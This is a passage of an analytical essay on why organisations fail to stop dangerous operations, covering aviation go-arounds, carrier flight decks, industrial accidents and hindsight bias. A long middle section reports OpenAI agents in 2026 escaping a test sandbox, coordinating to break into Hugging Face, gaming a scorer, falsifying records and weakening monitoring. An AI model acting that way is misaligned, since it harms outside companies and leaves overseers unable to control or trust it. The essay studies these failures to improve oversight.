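The Foundation also surveyed airline managers. Of the 880 people who opened the questionnaire, 164 finished it, and the researchers used 128 responses. Only 34 estimated how often crews across the industry complied. Their average estimate was 20%, nearly seven times the real figure.

The managers were more optimistic about their own airlines. The 54 who gave a compliance rate from their company's flight data reported an average of 44%. That average is hard to reconcile with an industry rate of 3%, though some of them may have worked at unusually disciplined airlines.

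The monitoring software may be part of the reason. Many airlines set it to report an approach only when the crew exceeds more than one limit, although exceeding any one usually requires a go-around. Managers therefore never hear about many violations, and pilots can reasonably conclude that nobody minds. Fewer than half of the surveyed pilots said their company reprimanded crews for landing from an unstable approach. Blajev and Curtis compare this to the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA. However, NASA's managers recorded each decision to accept the damaged seals, while many of these landings go unreported.

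### The danger of going around

Going around is a normal manoeuvre, but pilots get little practice at it. A short-haul pilot does it once or twice a year, and a long-haul pilot once every two or three years. They have to add a lot of power close to the ground, raise the nose, retract the flaps and wheels, and follow a new route, possibly among other aircraft. About one go-around report in ten records a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits or running short of fuel.

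Blajev and Curtis's project also reviewed 64 go-arounds from published investigations of events between 2000 and 2012. Nine ended in fatal accidents. If airlines made 25 million flights a year in that period and went around twice per thousand approaches, there was about one fatal accident per 72,000 go-arounds. By this estimate, going around is no safer on average than continuing an unstable approach. The comparison is very rough, because flying was more dangerous then than in the later years used for the earlier estimate, and the reviewers did not choose the cases at random. Crews in the fatal cases had often descended too low before deciding to go around, so an early go-around in clear weather is probably much safer.

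Still, stopping has dangers too large to ignore here, as it did at Chernobyl. If crews always followed the present rule, they would also make more than ten times as many go-arounds, unless they flew more carefully to avoid them. Blajev and Curtis therefore want airlines to stop requiring go-arounds for approaches that carry very little risk.

### Would looser limits work better?

Campbell and colleagues tested where the limits should be. In their first two simulator experiments, they started airline crews on approaches that were too fast, too high or off to one side, and made them land every time instead of going around, which showed how well pilots could recover. Starting at 300 feet instead of 500 made little difference to the touchdowns, but starting at 100 feet made them significantly worse.

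They propose simpler limits, checked at 1,000, 500 and 300 feet. A crew outside the limits at 1,000 or 500 feet could correct the problem and carry on, but a crew outside them at 300 feet would have to go around. Blajev and Curtis propose a similar final check at 300 feet, though their reviewers wanted a trial with airlines before the Foundation adopted it.

Relaxing a rule because people keep breaking it sounds like what NASA did with its O-rings, but the case here is stronger because the researchers had simulator crews fly approaches well outside the limits, in turbulence and on a wet runway, and found a height at which performance got worse. However, the crews had no passengers or schedule, and the experiments didn't show that pilots would respect the new limit. If pilots ignored it as often as the old one, they would be continuing unstable approaches about 25 seconds from the ground,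 with less time to recover.

### A flight deck where anyone can stop the work

On American aircraft carriers, even the most junior sailor on the flight deck can suspend flying immediately without asking a superior. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes this as a duty as well as a right. Officers may later review and criticise the decision, but they do not punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right. The researchers spent time aboard several carriers because these ships seemed to avoid the accidents that Perrow thought inevitable.

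Few airlines reprimand pilots for going around, so freedom from punishment can't be the whole explanation. Sailors on the deck also have many people checking the same work, while in an airliner often only one other person is in a position to object. Before each landing, the ship's crew sets four engines that control the cables used to stop the aircraft. Up to a dozen people around the ship may be listening as others repeat the settings, ready to react to anything unusual. By April 1987, the carrier Enterprise had made 250,000 of these landings, involving about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error.

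Constant training also helps. Almost the whole crew changes about every 40 months, so most people aboard are teaching or learning a job, and newcomers question established habits. Before a deployment, the crew spend weeks handling a few aircraft at a time and then gradually add more. When the Navy cut this preparation by two weeks on one ship to save money, the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment.

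Rochlin and colleagues did not report how often sailors stopped flying, or how often they should have and didn't, so there is no compliance rate to compare with the airlines' 3%. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that the flight deck is only one part of a carrier. Higher up, the researchers found the Navy much less willing to stop, and called it a "can-do" organisation that was reluctant to admit a ship was not ready until the situation was dangerous.

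## OpenAI's agents, May to October 2026: warnings, decisions to continue, and late stops

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had received three warnings by then. In late May, one of its teams saw agents misbehaving. On 27 June, on-call staff investigated an alert and advised that a test did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff took a compromised service offline, but the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended.

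The pilots in the previous section had a precise rule and mostly ignored it. Until August, OpenAI's staff relied more on their own judgement. The company then announced a stop rule that gave them thirty minutes to decide about a serious alert. On 20 September, an agent got onto the internet during training, and staff took about two and a half hours to stop it.

Most of the July dates and nearly all the evidence about staff decisions come from the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August 2026. OpenAI is describing its own staff's choices, whereas outside investigators questioned the people involved in most of the earlier accidents. Times are in UTC.

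### A test with the safeguards off

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI uses tests like this to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. To measure the most the agents could do, it ran ExploitGym without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking work. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic reviews of risky actions that OpenAI provides in its products. OpenAI relied on the closed environment, or sandbox, to contain them.

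The missing safeguards at OpenAI mattered a great deal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that adding ChatGPT's normal software and instructions can cut the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. At Chernobyl, by contrast, the protections that the crew disabled for their test probably made little difference.

Some of the tasks may also have been impossible, since 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up, and some tried riskier and riskier methods instead.

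OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that its developer did not intend and would not approve. The company ran them on many of its training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. A filter that blocks hacking would have spoiled a hacking test, but these monitors would not have interfered with it, because they could alert staff without restricting the agent. Piper Alpha's staff made a similar mistake when they kept the fire pumps on manual even when no diver was near the intakes.

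OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is probably generous, because the company had tuned that monitoring to the kinds of behaviour it found in this incident. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and staff had already received alerts without permanently stopping the tests.

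### Three warnings before the break-in

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to an ExploitGym run and advise that it need not stop |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity crashes a shared internal service |
| 5 July | Staff find that someone has taken control of the service, and take it offline |
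| 7 July | The evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the evaluations |
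| 20 July | OpenAI finds signs that its own agents were responsible and tells Hugging Face |

The sighting in late May was the weakest of the warnings, because the team had noticed only one agent on the message board and some internet use, in a company that runs huge numbers of agents. But it came at a useful time, while OpenAI was still training the model that later drove the attack, an internal research model it did not plan to release. In a later review, the company found that serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents became more common over one of the training runs that produced this model. Unlike running a pipeline, which does not teach it to leak, continuing this training probably made the agents more likely to misbehave later.

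The alert on 27 June was much clearer. A cybersecurity tool had detected suspicious activity on the internal network, and responders linked it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using an internal service as a message board and as a route to other systems. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who didn't work out what their readings meant until it was too late, OpenAI's responders understood what was happening and still advised that the run could continue.

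OpenAI's report records that advice but not the reasons for it. One plausible reason is that an alert about hacking is ambiguous when it comes from a hacking test. The agents are supposed to attack something, so it takes some thought to see that they are attacking the wrong thing. Reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, is also common, according to OpenAI, and most cases are simple shortcuts such as finding the answers on a public website. Staff who had seen many of those could easily have taken this for another one.

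The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that OpenAI launched on or after 7 July, so the advice of 27 June was not the decision that caused the break-in. Stopping the June run would not have been enough to prevent the attack. It would have helped mainly if it had made people think harder about the next run.

### Why the tests resumed on 7 July

The response on 5 July began well. An alert went off after the service crashed, and responders found an administrator account and other changes that should not have been there. They took the service offline the same day and cancelled the agents' access. Over the next day they blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported it to the software's maker. The evaluations then started again.

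This was a sensible way to deal with a software flaw, but the agents had looked for a flaw as another way to succeed at tasks they were stuck on. The new runs gave them the same kind of tasks, and so the same reason to look. They got back on the internet by a different method within about a day of the restart. Enbridge's supervisor allowed a second restart although no one had inspected the pipe. OpenAI's staff did inspect their system and repair the part the agents had broken, but they did not change the agents.

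The OpenAI team that saw the message board in late May and the responders who investigated the June alert already knew about it. The leaders in charge of the July response did not know that it existed or what the agents' communication meant. Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the board, which removed the most visible sign of the larger problem. Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor manufacturer, lost the warning about the emergency pumps between departments in much the same way.

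OpenAI partly blames the way it sorted incidents. It says agents can misbehave in new ways that do not fit the usual safety and security categories, and that recognising them may take specialists from several teams. People who read about a compromised service tend to fix the service, just as readers of the Davis-Besse summary learned only about a faulty valve.

The public doesn't know how much OpenAI would have lost by waiting, or how much damage the break-in did. But OpenAI later gave up two weeks of training on its newest models and put its largest planned run on hold. Going a few more days without one kind of evaluation would have been a small loss by comparison, and the staff had just learned that agents could take over a service inside the company.

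### What outside investigators found

OpenAI invited three researchers to visit from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems. They spent six days there and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found the new message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

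Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board during the attack. More than 90% quickly joined in, even though agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. A few refused. OpenAI describes one agent that held back because its instructions did not cover a real company's systems, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. Thiokol's managers and Enbridge's supervisor also dropped their doubts once someone else gave them a reason to proceed.

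Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that a person ended the attack. Activity fell on 12 July, when many agent runs finished, including those of all the main coordinators. The researchers do not know why so many ended at about the same time. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, so its staff cannot have ended those runs to stop the attack.

The researchers also found that agents had altered some of the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts they examined contained a false entry, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors use. The two teams may have examined different records. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the agents were trying to fool people rather than the scorer, but staff deciding whether to stop an agent may rely on the same kind of record.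 The pressurizer gauge at Three Mile Island also misled operators, although its reading had not been falsified.

This investigation covers almost none of the decisions by OpenAI's staff. Its terms excluded the company's response, its planned fixes, and the events of late May and 19 July. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, although the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cases they mention. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for their experiments.

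### Stopping the tests, then finding the models

The alert on 19 July concerned unusual activity inside OpenAI's network, and at first nobody had reason to link it to Hugging Face. Staff began stopping the evaluations 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. During that time, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters and reached stored passwords and keys.

By the next day OpenAI had blocked anyone from starting ExploitGym again. Shutting down the models took longer. On 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found one more version from the same family, which was handling little traffic, and shut it down.

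OpenAI had built the models and wanted them off, but it still needed ten days from the alert to find and stop them all. It has since started building tools that let staff halt every evaluation of a given type across the company, which suggests that staff had to do much of the work in July piece by piece.

The length of the delay depends on which warning was the first usable one. Staff began stopping the evaluations nearly eight weeks after the late May sighting, 22 days after the June alert and 14 days after the discovery of 5 July. The May sighting looks more important in hindsight than it could have at the time. But by 5 July staff had evidence that agents had seized control of an internal service, and they could have seen then that this was a reason to keep the tests off for longer.

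### The thirty-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a new stop rule on 18 August. OpenAI aims for its monitors to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, at any hour. If those teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

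OpenAI requires this monitoring for training and evaluations that involve tool use by its more capable models, starting with those at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that played a smaller part in the attack. The monitoring covers all tool use by Astra, a stronger model the company was then preparing. It adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

The rule requires OpenAI staff who want to continue an activity to show that nothing is wrong. If they are still unsure when the time runs out, the activity stops. NASA's managers instead wanted proof that the shuttle would fail, and Enbridge's ten-minute rule stopped applying as soon as somebody had an explanation.

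The new rule also makes the responders' decision easier, because a true alert leads to a pause however unimportant it seems. On 27 June they knew that the alert was true but judged that it did not matter enough to stop the run. But the deadline applies only to the most severe alerts, so someone still has to decide in advance which kinds of behaviour are severe. OpenAI was still working on those categories in August. If a similar alert were placed in a lower category, the staff on call could give the same advice.

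The thirty-minute limit may also be too long. If the alert takes half an hour to arrive and staff use their full half hour, the agents can run for an hour before anyone has to pause them. On the July message board, agents posted nearly 300 messages and files in an average half hour. By the calculation in the Knight Capital section, if an alert is as likely to be false as real, a half-hour check is worth making only if another half hour of misbehaviour would do less damage than the pause would. That could be true of an agent cheating on a test, but it is much less likely for one breaking into another company.

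Even so, the rule would have helped on 19 July. A page at 12:03 would have required a pause by 12:33, about two hours before the agents reached the stored passwords and keys.

Fortune (2026) described the rule as triggering an automatic pause, but OpenAI wrote only that it expects its teams to pause the activity. An automatic pause would happen even if everyone hesitated. In its August technical report, OpenAI said it was working on a way to end evaluations if the people it paged did not respond. That backup would not end an evaluation if someone acknowledged the page and then spent two hours investigating.

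Fortune also reported that Anthropic had built a system that blocks anything resembling an attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. This removes the half hour of checking. Its false alarms will interrupt more harmless work, but restarting a single task usually takes little time or effort.

### The first test of the rule, 20 September

On Sunday 20 September, an OpenAI model was training on a task that involved searching for information. It should have had access only to a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot.

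Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that a monitoring alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives slightly different times. It reports that the alert came within 15 minutes and that the run continued for another two and a half hours after the automatic shutdown failed. The two accounts are compatible, since 12 minutes is within 15 and the later times differ by only a few minutes. The agent therefore had access to the chatbot for roughly 2 hours and 40 minutes.

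A model that reaches the internet from a closed environment has presumably breached a critical security boundary. If OpenAI classed the alert as such a breach, its staff should have paused the run about 45 minutes after the first query, and they were two hours late. The alert was accurate, so they could not have shown it to be false.

OpenAI's stated explanation covers the escape but not the delay in stopping the run. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did detect the attempt, but that did not end it. The failed automatic stop explains why the run continued for the first few minutes, but not what happened between the acknowledgement, a quarter of an hour after the first query,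 and the manual stop.

The person who acknowledged the alert may have thought the run had already stopped. People who expect a machine to act may not check that it has, much as Enbridge's staff each assumed a colleague had looked at the pressure records. Or the person may have spent the time finding out what the agent was doing, as Knight's technicians did. The reason for the delay matters more than its length, because OpenAI would need to fix different things in each case.

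The agent seems to have done little harm, and the response was better than in July. Staff took less than half as long to stop the agent after the alert, which came within minutes of the misbehaviour instead of days. But this was an easier case. Staff had one agent to deal with instead of hundreds, the alert was correct, someone saw it almost at once, and the company had published a deadline a month earlier.

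### The stops that OpenAI did make

OpenAI stopped its models on several other occasions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a famous conjecture in mathematics. A limited group inside the company was using it when it began to fail in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

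That example is useful to compare with the summer's evaluations, because the same company responded very differently. OpenAI had limited the long-running model to a small number of users, who could do their work in other ways, and was already monitoring it closely. The evaluations involved far more agents and less monitoring, and the people who noticed problems were on different teams. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI chose to publish this example and may have had less successful ones.

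After the break-in, OpenAI paused its most advanced models wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet from its research computers. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly and then reviewed each type of work separately. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions, on the latest models it planned to release. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company said the new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

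Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" and that it was a good time to slow down, according to the newsletter thezvi. So the company made an expensive stop despite production pressure once the danger was public, though it had found a cheap stop harder to make in June, when only a few people inside the company knew about the problem.

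The September escape led to a wider pause. OpenAI said that it would never resume training the model involved, and it stopped all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It planned to resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system to look for others. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the escape. The wider pause was shorter than that, because it began later in the week of the escape. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October and said it had tightened security and barred internet access.

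OpenAI also disclosed in October that some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring, the safeguard that had worked best in September.

### What OpenAI says it missed, and what its critics say

On 26 August OpenAI published two accounts of the July incident. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter article for the public says that they "should have". The article also says that weaknesses in how the company passed on and responded to early warnings contributed to the incident. In it, OpenAI promises clearer rules on when to raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

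Those promises suggest that it was unclear in June and July who had the authority to stop a run. The staff on call on 27 June gave advice on whether to stop the run, which is different from having the authority to stop it. Under the new procedures, the people who receive the most severe alerts can end an experiment themselves. OpenAI also wants to build systems that shut down severe cases automatically.

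Much of the rest of OpenAI's plan is stronger sandboxes, more monitoring and better-behaved models. All of these could prevent harm, but only some address what went wrong with the stopping decisions. People already had evidence of a problem in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and they had a prompt and accurate alert on 20 September. More monitoring would not have changed these decisions unless the people receiving the alerts also acted differently.

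Some outsiders criticised OpenAI for letting the July test go so far, and one expert told Scientific American that this was "probably slightly reckless in some ways". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, agreed that the agents had gone "rogue" in the sense of going far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not in the sense of developing malicious goals of their own. Staff had good reason to stop an agent that was far outside its task, whatever its motives, so this more modest description does not make the delay easier to excuse.

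Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, argued that the September escape showed the August improvements to be insufficient. That is certainly true of the network restrictions and the automatic stop, though the monitoring performed better. Kahn also notes that there may have been another lapse that weekend. The research firm Transluce said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and OpenAI had not replied to questions about it.

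Other critics were more worried about what OpenAI had not disclosed. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published its technical report a month later. But in September outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed that episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). TechSpot reported that an agent also got around restrictions on an Australian government site for Medicare statistics in June, and that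 Australian authorities did not learn of it until September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

Late disclosure can also delay a stop. Outsiders had raised the alarm at Enbridge and Knight. Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July could have alerted OpenAI in the same way, but OpenAI read it as a customer and asked whether its own data was safe. Three days later, an internal alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents.

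The newsletter thezvi called OpenAI's account of its alignment problems both a total victory and a total defeat for LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long warned about dangerous AI, because everything was going as they had predicted. But the decision of 27 June can be explained without any theory about advanced AI. The people on call had an alert with a harmless explanation, from a system that often set off such alerts, and they let the system run. TechSpot reports that the Hugging Face attack has prompted a Senate investigation, and investigators could ask them why they made that decision.

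## What the cases share, where they differ, and whether they are a fair sample

The tables below compare the six accidents and OpenAI's two episodes. The Piper Alpha row covers the neighbouring platforms, whose managers kept pumping.

| Case | First usable warning | Stopping delay | Favoured innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Disc bursts on the overflow tank, 4:15 a.m. | 2 hours 7 minutes | The relief valve had shut and the circuit was too full |
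| Chernobyl | Power collapses, 00:28 | About 56 minutes, to a stop that failed | A dip in power that the crew could correct |
| Challenger | Engineers object to the cold, the evening before | Never stopped | The damage was within a known margin and the data on cold were inconclusive |
| Piper Alpha's neighbours | Mayday, 22:04 | About 36 and 56 minutes | Piper could handle its own fire |
| Enbridge | Leak alarm, 6:03 p.m. | 17 hours 15 minutes | A gap in the oil |
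| Knight Capital | Exchange phones, about 9:35 a.m. | About 40 minutes | None, but staff blamed the new code |
| OpenAI, July | Staff find a service taken over, 5 July | 14 days | A software flaw, since repaired |
| OpenAI, September | Monitoring alert | About 2.5 hours | Not known |

| Case | Who could stop it | Cost of stopping | Protections off or missing | Did the stop work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
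| Three Mile Island | The operators | Almost nothing | Emergency pumps turned down | Yes, too late for the core |
| Chernobyl | The operators, with the head of the test present | A test delayed by perhaps a year | Emergency cooling and an automatic scram | No, it added power |
| Challenger | NASA's managers and, in practice, Thiokol's | Hours or days of delay | Launch constraint waived | Nobody tried |
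| Piper Alpha's neighbours | Each platform's manager | Lost output and a restart | Piper's fire pumps on manual | Yes, but gas kept feeding the fire |
| Enbridge | The operator | About $210,000 a day | Ten-minute stop rule set aside | Yes |
| Knight Capital | No written rule | About $4.6 million for a day | Account limit not connected to anything | Yes, after a repair that spread the fault |
| OpenAI, July | Unclear | A few days without one kind of test | Product safeguards removed, no monitoring of reasoning | Yes, but finding all the models took ten days |
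| OpenAI, September | On-call staff | One interrupted training run | Automatic stop failed | Yes, by hand |

All eight cases gave a warning. This doesn't show that warnings are reliable, because a failure that gave no warning would not be on the list.

The cases differ in which of the later steps failed. At Three Mile Island and Enbridge, staff misread the signal. The managers near Piper Alpha knew the platform was burning but acted as though someone on shore had the authority to stop. In three cases people knew enough to stop and did not: Thiokol's managers withdrew their objection, Knight's technicians went looking for a bug, and OpenAI restarted its tests in July. At Chernobyl the shutdown itself failed, as did OpenAI's automatic stop in September.

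Several cases belong in more than one of these groups. Chernobyl's crew, for example, had also passed up a chance to let the reactor shut down when the power collapsed. But by this count, an organisation that perfected only one step would have prevented at most three of the eight failures.

### Patterns in most of the cases, and in only a few

In seven of the eight cases, something similar had already gone wrong. A valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a reactor at Leningrad had damaged its fuel, and hot gas had got past the seals on earlier shuttle flights. Enbridge had pumped oil into a broken pipe in 1991, and Knight had sent faulty quotes into the live market in 2011. At OpenAI, the June alert came before the July break-in, and the break-in came before what happened in September. At Piper Alpha, the earlier warning was a written report.

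*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar set of disasters and argues that people wrongly think of them as freak accidents, when organisations knew about the hazards beforehand and, for social, political and economic reasons, did not act on them. The eight cases mostly support this. But knowing about a hazard is less useful when there are thousands of them. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reports that the shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers in force at any time, on a little over 4,000 critical components. The booster joint was one of the components with a waiver. NASA could not have kept the shuttle grounded until it had cleared every waiver, so its managers needed some way to tell which ones were dangerous.

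In every case where the figures can be compared, stopping would have cost much less than the accident did. People also usually had an innocent explanation for what they were seeing, though not at Knight, where staff accepted that something was badly wrong.

Other patterns are less common than people often think. The evidence for production pressure, a popular explanation, is strongest at Thiokol, which reversed its advice after a customer objected. Investigators did not list it among their findings on Enbridge. Outsiders ended only the spill at Enbridge and possibly the trading at Knight. In most of the cases a protection was off or missing, but this clearly made a large difference in only three: the emergency pumps at Three Mile Island, the unconnected limit at Knight and the missing safeguards at OpenAI in July.

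### Where the cases disagree

Enbridge's staff broke their rules and NASA's managers mostly followed theirs, but the operators at Three Mile Island did both. They were following their training when they cut back the pumps, which was a mistake. However, they broke a plant procedure that required them to close the block valve whenever the discharge pipe was hotter than 130°F. The pipe had been hotter than that for weeks, and they had left the valve open. If they had obeyed that rule, the stuck relief valve could not have drained the reactor.

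The cases also point to different lessons about alarms. A shift supervisor at Three Mile Island testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, and the accident added more than a hundred. At Knight, no alarm sounded when the account passed its limit, and Chernobyl's operators had no gauge on the desk for the reading that mattered most. An extra alarm would have helped at Knight but added to the distraction at Three Mile Island.

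Acting faster is not always better. An earlier stop would have helped in most of the cases, but at Chernobyl pressing the shutdown button sooner might only have made the explosion happen earlier. Knight's technicians would have done better to disconnect the system sooner and take more time over the repair.

### How knowing the ending changes the evidence

The investigators of these accidents knew how they ended, and so do readers. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of knowing an outcome in three experiments in 1975, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

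Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read no ending. Four other groups each read a different ending, presented as true. In one version, students who read no ending gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, and those who read that the British won gave them 57%. Learning of an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons across events and groups, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

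Fischhoff then told 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In the third experiment, students guessed how other students who did not know the ending had answered. Those who knew the ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. Investigators face a similar task when they work out what an operator should have expected.

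The students also disagreed about which facts mattered. One sentence in the passage said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who thought the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 out of 7, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1.

This effect could bias the column of first usable warnings in the table above, because it is easy to pick out the reading that mattered once you know what broke. Choosing a different warning can change the delay a lot. For Knight, and for OpenAI in July, the delay is between three and four times as long when counted from the earliest warning.

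Judgements about whether people should have stopped are often less sensitive to hindsight. In Fischhoff's first experiment, learning the outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it on average, and multiplied them by 3.5 at most. Suppose we know about the spill and put the chance of a leak before Enbridge's second restart at 20%. Even with a high estimate of what waiting would cost, it was worth waiting for an inspection if the chance of a leak was above 0.3%. Hindsight would need to have multiplied our odds by about 80 for restarting to have been the better choice.

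The verdict that Piper Alpha's neighbouring platforms should have stopped is less secure. Under the earlier assumptions about costs, stopping was worthwhile if there was more than a 1% chance that their oil was feeding the fire. If we now put that chance at 5%, hindsight need only have inflated the odds about fivefold for the verdict to be wrong.

The real distortion could be larger than in the experiments, because learning the outcome had a bigger effect when that outcome had seemed unlikely, and even the least likely outcome tested had an initial estimate of about 6%. It could also be smaller, because attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated studies, lists three attempts. Two failed, including one from 2025, and one with 890 participants succeeded.

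### Judging a decision by its result

Hindsight bias changes how likely an outcome seems, while outcome bias makes people judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, separated the two biases by giving students the probabilities.

In one of Baron and Hershey's cases, a doctor chose to perform a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but had an 8% chance of killing him. Students rated the decision from −3 to 3, giving it an average of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the 20 students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but outcomes still affected their ratings. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and again found that outcomes affected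 the ratings.

Another of their experiments is closer to a stopping decision. A man chose a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have lost, but 9.3 when it would have won. Someone who shuts down a plant as a precaution also accepts a certain, modest result instead of a gamble. If the alarm proves false, colleagues learn that the plant could safely have kept running, and they are likely to think less of the decision. Since most alarms for rare faults are false, outcome bias will usually count against the person who stopped.

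At both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, a valve stuck and the crew cut back the emergency pumps, but only Davis-Besse's fuel survived. Derivan, who worked at Davis-Besse, recalls that the plant's report on the event did not call cutting back the pumps an error, because the person who wrote most of it had been in the control room and thought it was right. The regulator's regional office objected. After Three Mile Island, the same action became the main charge against the operators. Some of the difference in judgment is fair, since the Three Mile Island crew persisted in the mistake for much longer, but the first few minutes were nearly identical.

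### What we miss by studying disasters

As Baron and Hershey point out, governments rarely hold inquiries into decisions that turned out well. So the public record contains many ignored warnings that were followed by disaster and very few that weren't.

The plant in the first section shows how misleading this can be. Over a million days it had 100 real faults, and its alarm sounded on 10,089 days, 90 of them with a real fault. Suppose its operators ignored every alarm and every fault caused an accident. Then:

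P(ignored alarm | accident) = 90/100 = 90%

P(accident | ignored alarm) = 90/10,089 ≈ 0.9%

Nearly all of the accidents involved an ignored alarm. But an operator hearing an alarm needs to know how often such alarms are followed by an accident, and accident reports alone can't show that. Studying only disasters also makes the danger look easier to recognise than it was at the time. When stopping does little harm, however, as was the case at one plant, the operator can stop without first recognising the danger.

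The go-around data help because they include flights on which nothing happened. Crews did not start a go-around in 83% of the landing accidents and serious incidents that one task force studied, but about 97% of crews also carry on in ordinary unstable approaches. The 83% figure therefore doesn't show by itself that carrying on caused the accidents. The comparison is rough, since not all of those accidents began with an unstable approach and going around has its own dangers. Still, crews who don't crash clearly also carry on when the rules say to stop.

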